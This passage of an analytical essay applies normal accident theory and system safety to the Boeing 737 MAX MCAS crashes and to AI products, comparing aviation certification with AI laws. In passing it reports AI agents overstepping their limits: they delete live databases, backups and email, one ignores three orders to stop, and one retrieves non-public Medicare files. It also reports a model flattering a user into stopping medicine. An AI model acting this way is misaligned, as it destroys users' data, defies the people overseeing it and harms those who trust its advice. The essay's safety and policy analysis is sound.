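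Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a blocked filter interrupted the flow of cooling water. The backup valves were closed, and a tag hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck, and its indicator light was wrong. Perrow writes that staff could easily have handled each failure separately. The operators followed their training, which made things worse, until someone who arrived about two hours later saw what was happening. The third person in the cockpit on the Lion Air flight to Jakarta may have helped in a similar way.

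Perrow counts an accident as a typical system accident only if "no one did anything seriously wrong", including designers and managers. He excludes the Chernobyl explosion and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger because people made large, avoidable mistakes in both.

### Three readings of MCAS

MCAS could count as tightly coupled. One vane's reading moved the stabilizer in a fixed sequence without anyone's approval, and a pilot who trimmed against it had five seconds before the next command. But the Lion Air 610 crew had some slack, since they held MCAS off for several minutes. Extending the flaps had also stopped it for a while, and Perrow counts safeguards that people find by chance as a sign of loose coupling. Even if MCAS was tightly coupled, that alone would not make the crash a normal accident, since dams are also tightly coupled and Perrow treats their failures as component-failure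 accidents.

Interactive complexity fits better. One faulty vane set off several warnings as well as MCAS, so it looked to the pilots like several faults. Like Three Mile Island, Lion Air 610 involved a series of smaller failures, including an inaccurate replacement sensor, a broken alert and an incomplete report from the previous flight's captain.

However, Boeing's engineers had expected a false reading to both activate MCAS and shake the control column. The combination surprised the pilots, but in a system accident the designers would not have expected it either.

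The second crash is further evidence against this reading. Downer points out that a particular normal accident is unlikely to happen twice, because it depends on a rare coincidence. Suppose an accident requires five independent conditions, each present on one flight in 100. All five would coincide once in 10 billion flights, or about once in 27,000 years for a fleet making 1,000 flights a day. If the accident requires only a sensor fault that occurs on one flight in 100,000, the same fleet would have an accident about every 100 days. These numbers are invented, but two crashes in less than five months look much more like the result of a single fault.

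The remaining interpretation is that neither complexity nor coupling explains the MCAS accidents. Boeing could have foreseen a false reading from one sensor, since its employees had asked about it, and could have guarded against it, since the MCAS on its tanker already used at least two sensors. An article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues that Boeing's staff "were not stumped by the complexity or unpredictability of a new technology".

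Downer's treatment of an earlier case supports this view. Perrow's book classifies repeated failures of a cargo-door latch on the DC-10 airliner as normal accidents. Downer reclassifies them as component-failure accidents because the latch was a single point of failure, as the sensor was for MCAS.

The crashes were therefore component-failure accidents, even though they happened in a kind of system that is prone to normal accidents. Complexity helps explain why the pilots struggled to understand the failure, but not why Boeing let one bad sensor move the stabilizer.

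### What concealment adds

Complexity, in Perrow's sense, depends partly on what operators can see and understand, so the same link between the vane and the stabilizer can be linear for one person and complex for another. An engineer who knew the design could predict that a high vane reading would lead to nose-down trim, but the Lion Air pilots saw the trim moving and had no way of knowing why. Telling pilots about MCAS could therefore have made the system less complex for them without changing any physical link.

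Concealment also leaves people less time to respond. Encyclopedia.com's entry *Normal Accidents* explains that interacting failures do not cause a normal accident if people have enough time to solve the problem. If a crew has 60 seconds before an aircraft becomes unrecoverable, and the remedy takes ten seconds, a crew that recognises the fault in 15 seconds has 35 to spare, but one that needs 55 seconds will be too late, even though the aircraft has behaved in the same way.

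In a true normal accident, nobody could have warned the operators about the interaction because nobody had thought of it. Boeing could have explained MCAS before the first crash, and did so in a message to airlines 12 days after it. Concealing MCAS made the accident more like a normal one for the pilots, but also more avoidable, since Boeing could have warned them. Similarly, though on a much smaller scale, OpenAI knew why the router in Codex sent some requests to a weaker model, while developers were left wondering why the answers had changed.

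Disclosure can give operators time, but it does not loosen the coupling. The Ethiopian crew could have known about MCAS and seem to have used the cutout switches, but by then the aircraft was badly out of trim.

### Other explanations of the crashes

Downer argues that **epistemic accidents** are unavoidable even though they don't fit Perrow's theory. In these accidents, engineers rely on a reasonable belief that turns out to be false. His example is Aloha Airlines flight 243, a Boeing 737 that lost an 18-foot section of its fuselage over Hawaii in 1988. Boeing had pressurised and depressurised a test section 150,000 times, twice the number it expected in the aircraft's life, without producing major cracks. But the test section was new, properly bonded and in a dry laboratory, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old, had faulty bonding and flew in salty air.

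Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS also left out the conditions that mattered. Here, though, Boeing had evidence against its assumption, including the test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond. Downer's later article, *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, describes the MAX crashes as "rooted in avoidable design shortcomings", which suggests that he would not call them epistemic accidents either.

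Downer expects epistemic accidents to be more common in highly innovative systems, which could well include language models. These accidents tend to recur until engineers correct the false belief behind them, so investigating them is especially useful.

**System safety.** The engineer Nancy Leveson and her colleagues agree with Perrow about what makes systems dangerous but not about what to do. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) call him too pessimistic because the only engineering remedy he considers is redundancy (backup parts and extra protective devices). They accept that redundancy can backfire. In 1966, a piece of zirconium added to the Fermi reactor in Michigan for safety broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. But engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. They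 can also limit harm without predicting every cause, as lifeboats do whatever sinks the ship.

System safety also covers accidents in which every component works as specified but the combination is unsafe. After the false reading, MCAS followed its design, so more reliable software would not have helped. The redesign added redundancy by using a second sensor, but it also restricted MCAS to one activation per event and limited its authority. Those restrictions would reduce the harm even if both sensors were wrong.

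Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies Leveson's ideas to AI, using the MAX as an example. He advises developers to assume that their system will fail and to show how they would prevent harm when it does. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), whose title refers to a common accuracy score for classifiers, objects that many approaches to AI confuse safety with better performance and shift responsibility to front-line developers or users. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes actions by hand is open to the objection about shifting responsibility, given how few dangerous commands its testers rejected.

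**Normalization of deviance.** The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed this idea from her study of Challenger. NASA had seen damage to the shuttle's seals on earlier flights, and each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, attribute this drift to four things:

- commercial or political pressure to keep going
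- treating past success as proof of safety
- divisions within an organisation that keep warnings from reaching the people who decide
- regulators who become too close to the companies they oversee

They find all four in AI companies. For example, a release that causes no disaster can make it harder to argue for stricter standards next time, and the companies largely write and enforce their own safety policies.

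The account fits some of Boeing's conduct well, such as its continued delivery of aircraft with a disagreement alert it knew was broken. But the decision to play down MCAS looks more like a deliberate choice than a gradual loss of standards, because employees were already discussing how to describe the system in 2013, long before any safe flights could have reassured them.

Barkett and colleagues concede that, for AI companies, "consistency is not proof", because a company may relax a safety rule out of complacency or because it has learned that the rule was unnecessary. They suggest checking what happened before each revision. If policies tend to change after a competitor's release and not after new safety findings, complacency is the more likely explanation.

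The four accounts differ in what they predict and recommend:

| Account | What it predicts | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Normal accidents | A different combination of small failures each time | Simplify the system, loosen the coupling or don't build it |
| Epistemic accidents | Repeated failures until engineers correct a false belief | Innovate slowly and study every failure |
| System safety | Accidents even when every part works as specified | Remove hazards and limit what the system can do |
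| Normalization of deviance | Weaker standards after a run of apparent successes | Give independent people the power to stop a release |

System safety offers the most useful advice about MCAS because its remedies work whether the designers were unlucky, mistaken or complacent. It explains less well why Boeing did not give the MAX the safeguards it had already used on its tanker.

### Why the theory is hard to test

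Complexity and coupling have no agreed units. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2015), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both normal accident theory and its main rival for "ambiguity about key concepts". According to Downer, the sociologist Andrew Hopkins has objected that people can disagree about whether any given accident was normal. Perrow and Downer, for example, classify the DC-10 latch differently. Downer replies that a category can be useful even if its borderline cases are disputed.

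A claim that an accident will happen eventually is also hard to disprove. If a plant runs safely for 30 years, a defender of the theory can say that the coincidence has not happened yet, or that the plant was never tightly coupled.

The rival theory of "high reliability organisations" shows the difficulty. Its supporters studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and argued that good training and a strong safety culture can keep complex, tightly coupled systems safe. Dulac and colleagues reply that these systems are loosely coupled. Controllers, for instance, keep aircraft far enough apart to have time to correct a mistake. This reply is reasonable because it rests on how air traffic control works. But if people classify a system as loosely coupled only because it has been safe, no safe system could count as evidence against Perrow's theory.

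A fair test would measure complexity and coupling first and compare accident rates afterwards. Perrow cites a 1999 study of the petroleum industry by Wolf and Berniker that measured both properties and, in his view, supported the theory. He also criticises investigators for looking only at failures. If they find two conditions at a plant that had an accident, they rarely check how many safe plants have both.

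Public knowledge of AI agents has the same gap. People report deleted databases, but they rarely report agents that had the same access and caused no trouble. A company could do better by recording which systems each agent can change and how much time a person has to reverse its actions, then comparing these records with later incidents.

### Three AI arrangements on the grid

Researchers have applied the theory to AI for several years. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) cites a 2018 argument by Maas that AI is prone to normal accidents because it is opaque and fast, its designers have competing aims, and companies race one another. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) says that giving AI components a broader role makes the whole system harder to understand. These are general claims, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) cautions that applying the theory to a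 particular deployment requires an account of the interactions involved.

The arrangements below differ mainly in their coupling. The placements are a matter of judgement, since nobody has measured either property in these products.

| Arrangement | Interactions | Coupling |
|---|---|---|
| A chat answer that a person reads first | Complex | Loose |
| An agent with live credentials | Complex | Tight, unless permissions or delays loosen it |
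| Many products relying on one model | Complex, because they share a component | Usually loose between products |

In a chat product, system prompts, classifiers and routers can combine in ways that neither the user nor the business deploying it understands. But someone who reads an answer before using it can doubt it, ask again or look elsewhere. This slack disappears if the person runs suggested code without reading it, or is too distressed to judge the advice.

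*Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that agents can fail because of faulty code, invented facts, how their software coordinates the work, how their internal state changes and how their surroundings respond. An agent with live credentials can also act on a mistake immediately, so it belongs in the same part of the grid as a nuclear plant, though usually with far less at stake.

As with MCAS, this does not make every accident normal. Replit's agent could delete live data because testing and production shared a database, which was a preventable design fault. The deletion of Summer Yue's email was closer to a system accident, because by her account it took a lost instruction, wide permissions and failed attempts to stop the agent. But read-only access would have prevented it. Researchers have now reproduced the failure, so a company could hardly call a repeat unforeseeable.

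When many AI products run on one model, that model is what Perrow calls a common-mode connection, because one fault in it can affect them all. Suppose ten products each fail on 1% of days. If they use separate models and fail independently, all ten will almost never fail on the same day. If every failure comes from one shared model, all ten fail together on 1% of days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but when the shared model fails, customers can't switch to another of the ten products.

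Systems can fail at the same time without causing one another to fail. A bad update might affect a recipe assistant and a bank's chatbot on the same morning without either harming the other. Similarly, many computer systems could not handle the date change in the year 2000, but their failures stayed isolated. Perrow concluded that the world was less tightly coupled than many had thought.

The coupling tightens when products act on one another's output. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes how an unchecked error can pass from one agent to the next and argues that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) warns that errors may spread faster among agents that are too closely connected and too similar, as agents built on the same model might be.

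Using several models would reduce this risk, but a business would have more components to understand and test. It would also need to know which model each product uses, because a backup that runs on the same model may fail at the same time.

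## Where the comparison fails: fixed aircraft, changing software

An airline that buys a 737 MAX knows which design it is getting, because the FAA has approved the design and each aircraft must match it. A business that builds on a language model usually has no such assurance, and the model may change by next month. Some differences between aircraft and AI products make the products less dangerous than MCAS was, while others make hidden automated authority harder to control.

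### What testing can establish

An airliner is built for one purpose, and its engineers know the range of speeds, altitudes and angles at which it can fly safely. Test pilots can fly to the edges of this range, called the flight envelope. A general-purpose model has no comparable limits. A supermarket may intend its recipe assistant for planning dinners, but a shopper can ask it about a rash or a tax return.

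Engineers can also estimate the risk of failures too rare to test for by calculating it from the failure rates of the parts. Airliner designers aim for no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, which would take one aircraft about 114,000 years to fly. If a sensor gives a false reading once in 100,000 hours, and two sensors fail independently, both will be wrong in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours.

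Nobody can do this calculation for a language model, because its weights don't divide into parts with known failure rates. Developers have to sample its answers instead. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a million such tests, the rate could still be as high as about three per million, which for a product that handles a billion requests a day would mean 3,000 failures a day. This estimate also assumes that the test questions resembled the real ones.

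This difference explains little about MCAS. Boeing could have simulated a faulty sensor but didn't, and it made MCAS much more powerful late in development.

The difference also applies mainly to the model itself. Much of what surrounds a model is ordinary software with fixed rules, so a developer can test whether a stop command ends a run, whether a read-only password blocks a deletion, or whether a notice appears when a router switches models. Several of the failures involving agents and routers were in this testable software.

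### Approval before release

*Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (Elias, 2021) explains that a new airliner needs three kinds of certificate before it carries passengers. A type certificate approves the design, a production certificate allows the manufacturer to build copies, and an airworthiness certificate confirms that each finished aircraft matches the design. No regulator had to approve ChatGPT, Claude or Grok before release.

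The FAA approved the MAX with MCAS in it, but did not certify the plane as a new aircraft. In March 2017 it amended a certificate it had first granted for the 737 in 1967, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. A manufacturer seeking an amendment generally has to show that its changes meet current rules, but the FAA can sometimes waive a rule if the design is equally safe without it.

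Boeing's own staff also did part of the checking. Under Organization Designation Authorization, the FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer do certification work on its behalf, a practice Congress had encouraged. The practical case for delegation is strong, since the manufacturer knows its design best and the agency has limited staff, but those employees work for the company seeking certification. The Belfer Center's *Public Policy Recommendations from the Control Room of the Three Mile Island*, a commentary published less than three weeks after the second crash, argues that new technology has outgrown many regulators' resources and that this led the FAA to delegate so much to Boeing.

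One bad approval is weak evidence that certification achieves nothing. Boeing had to write down its hazard ratings and the assumptions about pilots behind them, so the NTSB could later examine those assumptions and find the fault in them. The House committee obtained about 600,000 pages from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. If an AI company never has to state how it expects users to respond, investigators will have much less evidence to examine.

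### How long it takes to undo a change

The MAX was grounded for 20 months while Boeing redesigned MCAS and regulators reviewed the result. OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days. Being quick to fix is an advantage of AI products, and requiring prior approval could reduce it. Even when Boeing finally hurried to repair the alert for disagreeing sensors, 103 days passed between its new requirements and the FAA's certification of the software. If a chatbot company had to wait that long to fix a dangerous behaviour, it would have to withdraw the product or leave the fault in place.

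But a company that can fix a product for everyone in a day can also spread a harmful change just as quickly. Suppose an update reaches 500 million people and seriously harms one in a million of them, or 500 people, before the company withdraws it four days later. If the company had given the update to only 1% of users for those four days, it would have harmed five. The harm rate is invented, and five cases among five million users might be too few for anyone to notice, but the smaller release would still limit the harm while it lasted.

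Reversing a change quickly also depends on someone finding the problem and the company acting on it. The flaw in Copilot's audit log lasted about a year after a researcher first disclosed it, although Microsoft took only weeks to fix it once it started work on the repair.

### Trained pilots and untrained users

An AI company that relies on users to catch errors assumes more than Boeing did, because Boeing's pilots were trained and a chatbot's users may have no training at all. Usually, though, less is at stake when a chatbot makes an error.

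The law does little to close this gap. The EU's AI Act originally required organisations to ensure that staff who use AI understand it well enough. In 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), organisations need only "take measures to support" that understanding and need not guarantee any particular level of it. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the stricter duty burdened small companies in particular. The duty has never covered ordinary customers, only staff and others who operate AI on an organisation's behalf.

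That concession is reasonable for a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements, but not for a company that depends on its staff to stop an agent. Training also can't prepare people for what it leaves out, and the pilots' training left out MCAS. A company can't expect millions of untrained users to study a manual, which is a reason for clearer notices and safer defaults.

### Which failures cannot be undone

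A crash cannot be undone, while most of the AI failures described so far were at least partly recoverable. Whether a failure can be undone depends on the kind of harm and on what someone had prepared.

| Harm | Can it be undone? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted data | Only if a separate copy survives | Jason Lemkin recovered his database; the agent at PocketOS deleted the backups too |
| Exposed information | No, although the reader can delete its copy | OpenAI's agent retrieved non-public files from the Medicare portal |
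| Faulty work | Yes, once somebody finds the fault | A Codex user could check code that a weaker model had written |
| Advice that someone acts on | Sometimes not | A user reported that GPT-4o supported a decision to stop taking medicine |
| Injury or death | No | Frontal crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use killed 14 people |

Whether an agent's failure can be undone depends partly on luck. The agent that reached the Medicare portal could have done the same thing to a server that held patients' records. As companies give agents access to more systems, past recoveries become a less reliable guide to how much harm the next failure will do.

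### What the 2020 law changed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, a month after the FAA cleared the MAX to fly again. Part of it comes close to a legal definition of hidden automated authority. The FAA must require airliner manufacturers to describe any system that controls a safety-critical function, or changes the flight path or speed, "without being commanded by the flight crew", according to the text published by govinfo. The description has to cover how the system works, what it is for and how it can fail. Manufacturers must also disclose:

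- any failure they expect to be hazardous or catastrophic
- poor handling that meets the rules only with the help of software, which was the reason for MCAS
- their safety assessments of such systems
- new information or design changes that would materially alter what they have already submitted

The last duty covers changes like the one that made MCAS stronger. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information*, a policy notice signed in March 2026, counts a change as material if it could affect an assumption about human factors or pilot training. Applicants should report a change once it is more likely than not to enter the final design. If these terms had applied in March 2016, Boeing would almost certainly have had to report the stronger MCAS once its managers approved it.

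The FAA also could not easily agree now to leave MCAS out of the manual, because manuals must describe any such system and what pilots should do if it malfunctions. A manufacturer that knowingly breaks these rules risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and the FAA must consider how long the company withheld the information. A separate penalty of up to $1 million applies to each aircraft that a manufacturer knowingly presents for certification even though it doesn't match the approved design. The broken sensor alert could have led to this second penalty. These sums are small for a company the size of Boeing, but an individual who knowingly makes a false statement about such a system can also lose an airline pilot's licence.

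Congress still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, but under stricter rules. As Elias describes the law, the FAA must approve each person whom a manufacturer proposes for this work, and supervisors may not harass or threaten those people. The agency may not reward its own staff for meeting certification deadlines. Most relevant to MCAS, it may not delegate a system safety assessment until it has reviewed and validated the assumptions about human behaviour, which would have included Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

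*Flight crew alerting*, another provision of the U.S. Code, bars the issue of new airliner type certificates after 26 December 2022 unless the aircraft's alerts help the crew decide what to deal with first. It exempts applications made before 27 December 2020. The Code also instructs the FAA to make companies list all new systems and planned changes in a single document when they apply to amend a certificate. A reader of that list would be more likely to notice that several small changes add up to a large one.

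The FAA has been slow to turn the disclosure duty into detailed rules. It proposed a regulation in January 2024, in *Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2024), but its notice of March 2026 was still extending an interim policy from 2023. The notice has no legal force of its own. In it, the FAA also maintains that manufacturers already submit this information under older rules, even if they don't label it as safety-critical. If so, the new duty may produce less new information than it seems to. Labelling still matters, because Southwest's slides show that a company can describe a system without making clear how much the description matters.

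The duty leaves out supplemental type certificates, which approve changes to an existing aircraft and are available to companies other than its manufacturer. This gap would be larger in AI because many AI products are changes of this kind, in which a business adds its own instructions and tools to another company's model.

### Four ways to control a change

Aviation regulators require approval of an aircraft's design and of later changes to it. Other industries have had to deal with products whose software changes more often.

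Carmakers in the EU must follow UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates. They must keep a system for managing updates, which an authority inspects, determine whether an update affects anything the car's approval covers, and inform the owner about it. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the government intervenes afterwards through recalls, so Tesla could change Autopilot through a software update before NHTSA had established whether the change worked.

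The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can accept some changes to a medical device in advance, through a process designed partly for devices that use machine learning. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan, which sets out the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one and what the risks are. If the FDA accepts the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. Other changes may need a new application.

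The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for systems it classes as high-risk. These systems need a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. For a system that keeps learning in use, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

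An advance plan of expected changes would have suited MCAS well. It might have allowed Boeing to adjust the system within its original limit of 0.6 degrees at high speed, and a change to 2.5 degrees at low speed would clearly have fallen outside it. Such a plan is harder to write for GPT-4o, because OpenAI could have listed fresher data and better memory as expected changes, but the model's flattery came from combining them.

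A plan for a chatbot would therefore need to set limits on behaviour as well as list changes, and to compare each version with the one originally assessed. If each update may raise the error rate by up to 10% over the previous version's, five updates can raise it by 61% (1.1^5 ≈ 1.61) without breaking the limit.

Any rule of this kind gives companies a reason to call a change small. The AI Act gives high-risk AI systems already on the market a grace period, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes, but generally ends it when a system's design changes significantly. A provider could therefore save money by describing a new function as an extension of an old one, much as Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS as an addition to Speed Trim.

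The Omnibus addresses one version of this problem fairly well. Its preamble lets the provider determine a system's intended purpose, and a convenience feature with no bearing on safety doesn't count as a safety component. But a system does count if its failure would endanger people's health and safety, whatever the provider calls it. A company could not avoid that classification by presenting something like MCAS as a handling aid. This example is only illustrative, because the EU regulates aircraft mainly through separate aviation law.

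### What AI laws require

The main duties on notice, logs, human oversight and incidents apply to different products from different dates.

| Law and what it covers | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: the most capable general-purpose models | Report serious incidents to the authorities | 2 August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: systems that deal directly with people | Tell people that they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
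| EU AI Act: high-risk systems in areas such as hiring or education | Keep logs, allow human oversight, report serious incidents | 2 December 2027 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems built into regulated products | The same | 2 August 2028 |
| California's SB 53: developers of the most advanced models | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | 1 January 2026 |
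| New York's RAISE Act: large developers of such models | Report safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

CMS, a law firm, gives the 2025 date for general-purpose models. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. COBALT, another law firm, says the transparency duties kept their original date. AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, confirms that the EU did not postpone the duty on systems that deal directly with people. The EU did give products already on the market until 2 December 2026 to start marking AI-generated content.

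Two provisions of the high-risk rules bear directly on MCAS. Providers must design a system so that the people overseeing it can stay alert to the danger of trusting it too much, and so that they can stop it and leave it in a safe state. The cutout switches would arguably have failed the second requirement, because they left the Ethiopian aircraft trimmed nose-down. Ending an agent's process halfway through a deletion might fail it too.

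### Whether these laws would have required notice

These laws would not have required OpenAI to tell ChatGPT users that it had moved a message to another model. The EU's rule requires companies to tell people that they are talking to a machine, which ChatGPT's users already knew, but it does not require them to identify the model.

The same is true of Codex. California's law was in force by February 2026, but it requires a report about a new model and does not require a notice when a different model answers. The EU Act's rules for high-risk systems, due in December 2027, would not have changed this either, because a coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system.

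GPT-4o's update came before any of the duties in the table. A similar update today might count as a substantial modification in California, which would require a published report. That report would cover matters such as the model's intended uses and, for the largest companies, catastrophic risks, but it would not have to mention flattery. xAI's edits to Grok's instructions would be even harder to bring under these duties, since they changed a few lines of text and not the model itself.

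The laws on incidents would not have covered what the agents did either. California's definition of a critical safety incident centres on death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk, and also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer. Deleting an inbox or database doesn't meet that definition, and on the published facts the breach of the Medicare portal probably doesn't either. Even when an incident qualifies, the developer reports it to a public authority, and none of these duties would have required OpenAI to write to Services Australia.

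Other laws may still apply. Arizona accuses OpenAI of concealment in its lawsuit over ChatGPT's flattery, and courts can apply general rules on deception to AI without a special statute. But users have to suspect something before they can complain about it, and hidden switches make them less likely to suspect anything.

### The argument against a type certificate for AI

The strongest objection to aviation-style approval of AI is that regulators would have no firm standards to apply. Aircraft designers have published standards to meet, but the EU has just had to delay its rules for high-risk AI because comparable standards were late. Without them, a certificate would mostly confirm that a company had completed the paperwork. People might also mistake it for proof that a model was safe for any use.

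Regulators would also depend on AI companies more than the FAA depended on Boeing, because the companies employ many of the people who understand the largest models, and they hold the test results. Regulators would probably delegate approval work to the companies, which would create the same conflict of interest that Boeing had. The cost of approval would be hardest on small firms, while a large firm could hire a department to handle the process.

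Aviation regulators have been cautious about machine learning. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI safety separates "learned" AI, whose training ends before it enters service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing in use. EASA, the FAA's European counterpart, has begun its guidance with models that manufacturers freeze before approval, and with functions that assist a person or work alongside one. A frozen model that recognises a runway from a camera image has a defined task and a known set of conditions, unlike a chatbot that a company updates every few weeks. It would therefore be odd to expect an ordinary type certificate to work for the chatbot first.

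### The argument for borrowing parts of it

Aviation rules differ by type of aircraft. Elias notes that the FAA doesn't certify the lightest powered aircraft, that two-seat sport aircraft follow standards written by industry, and that airliners face the strictest rules. When a design is too novel for the existing standards, the agency can write special conditions for it. A lack of standards is therefore a reason to start narrowly, but not necessarily to do nothing.

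The EU has already written one rule that requires neither approval nor a list of permitted uses. It bans AI systems built to make intimate images of real people without their consent. It also bans general systems for which such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A company can't defend itself by saying that nobody intended the result. This method suits harms that lawmakers can name in advance, which now include hidden switching and unauthorised deletion.

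Three parts of the aviation system seem worth copying for AI products with real authority, such as agents that can change live data or make payments.

A developer would give customers a description of every function that can override a user's choice or act without a command, including how it fails, much as pilots now get one in the manual. If secrecy protects a safeguard against attackers, the developer could give the details to a regulator and tell customers only that the safeguard exists.

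The FAA now has to validate assumptions about pilots before it delegates a safety assessment. Similarly, an AI company that relies on people to reject dangerous commands could have to test whether they do and publish the results. Anthropic's result of 13.6% shows that such a test is possible and that the result can be bad enough to change a product.

**Reports of near misses.** According to the Belfer Center's commentary, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in September 1977, and the operators regained control. The regulator, the reactor's manufacturer and the plant's owner did not warn other plants with the same design. Eighteen months later, a similar valve stuck at Three Mile Island. American airlines and repair shops have to report serious defects to the FAA even when nobody is hurt. The AI laws in California and the EU mostly require reports only after serious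 harm, so an agent that ignores three orders to stop and deletes only email would not appear in anyone's records unless its user posted about it.

None of these measures would require a regulator to judge a whole model or stop a company from repairing a fault the same day. They would still take time and money, and a long disclosure that nobody reads would help little, as the 319-page system card for Claude Fable 5 suggests. The case for them is strongest where an agent can do something irreversible before a person has time to object, and weak for a recipe assistant that only produces text.
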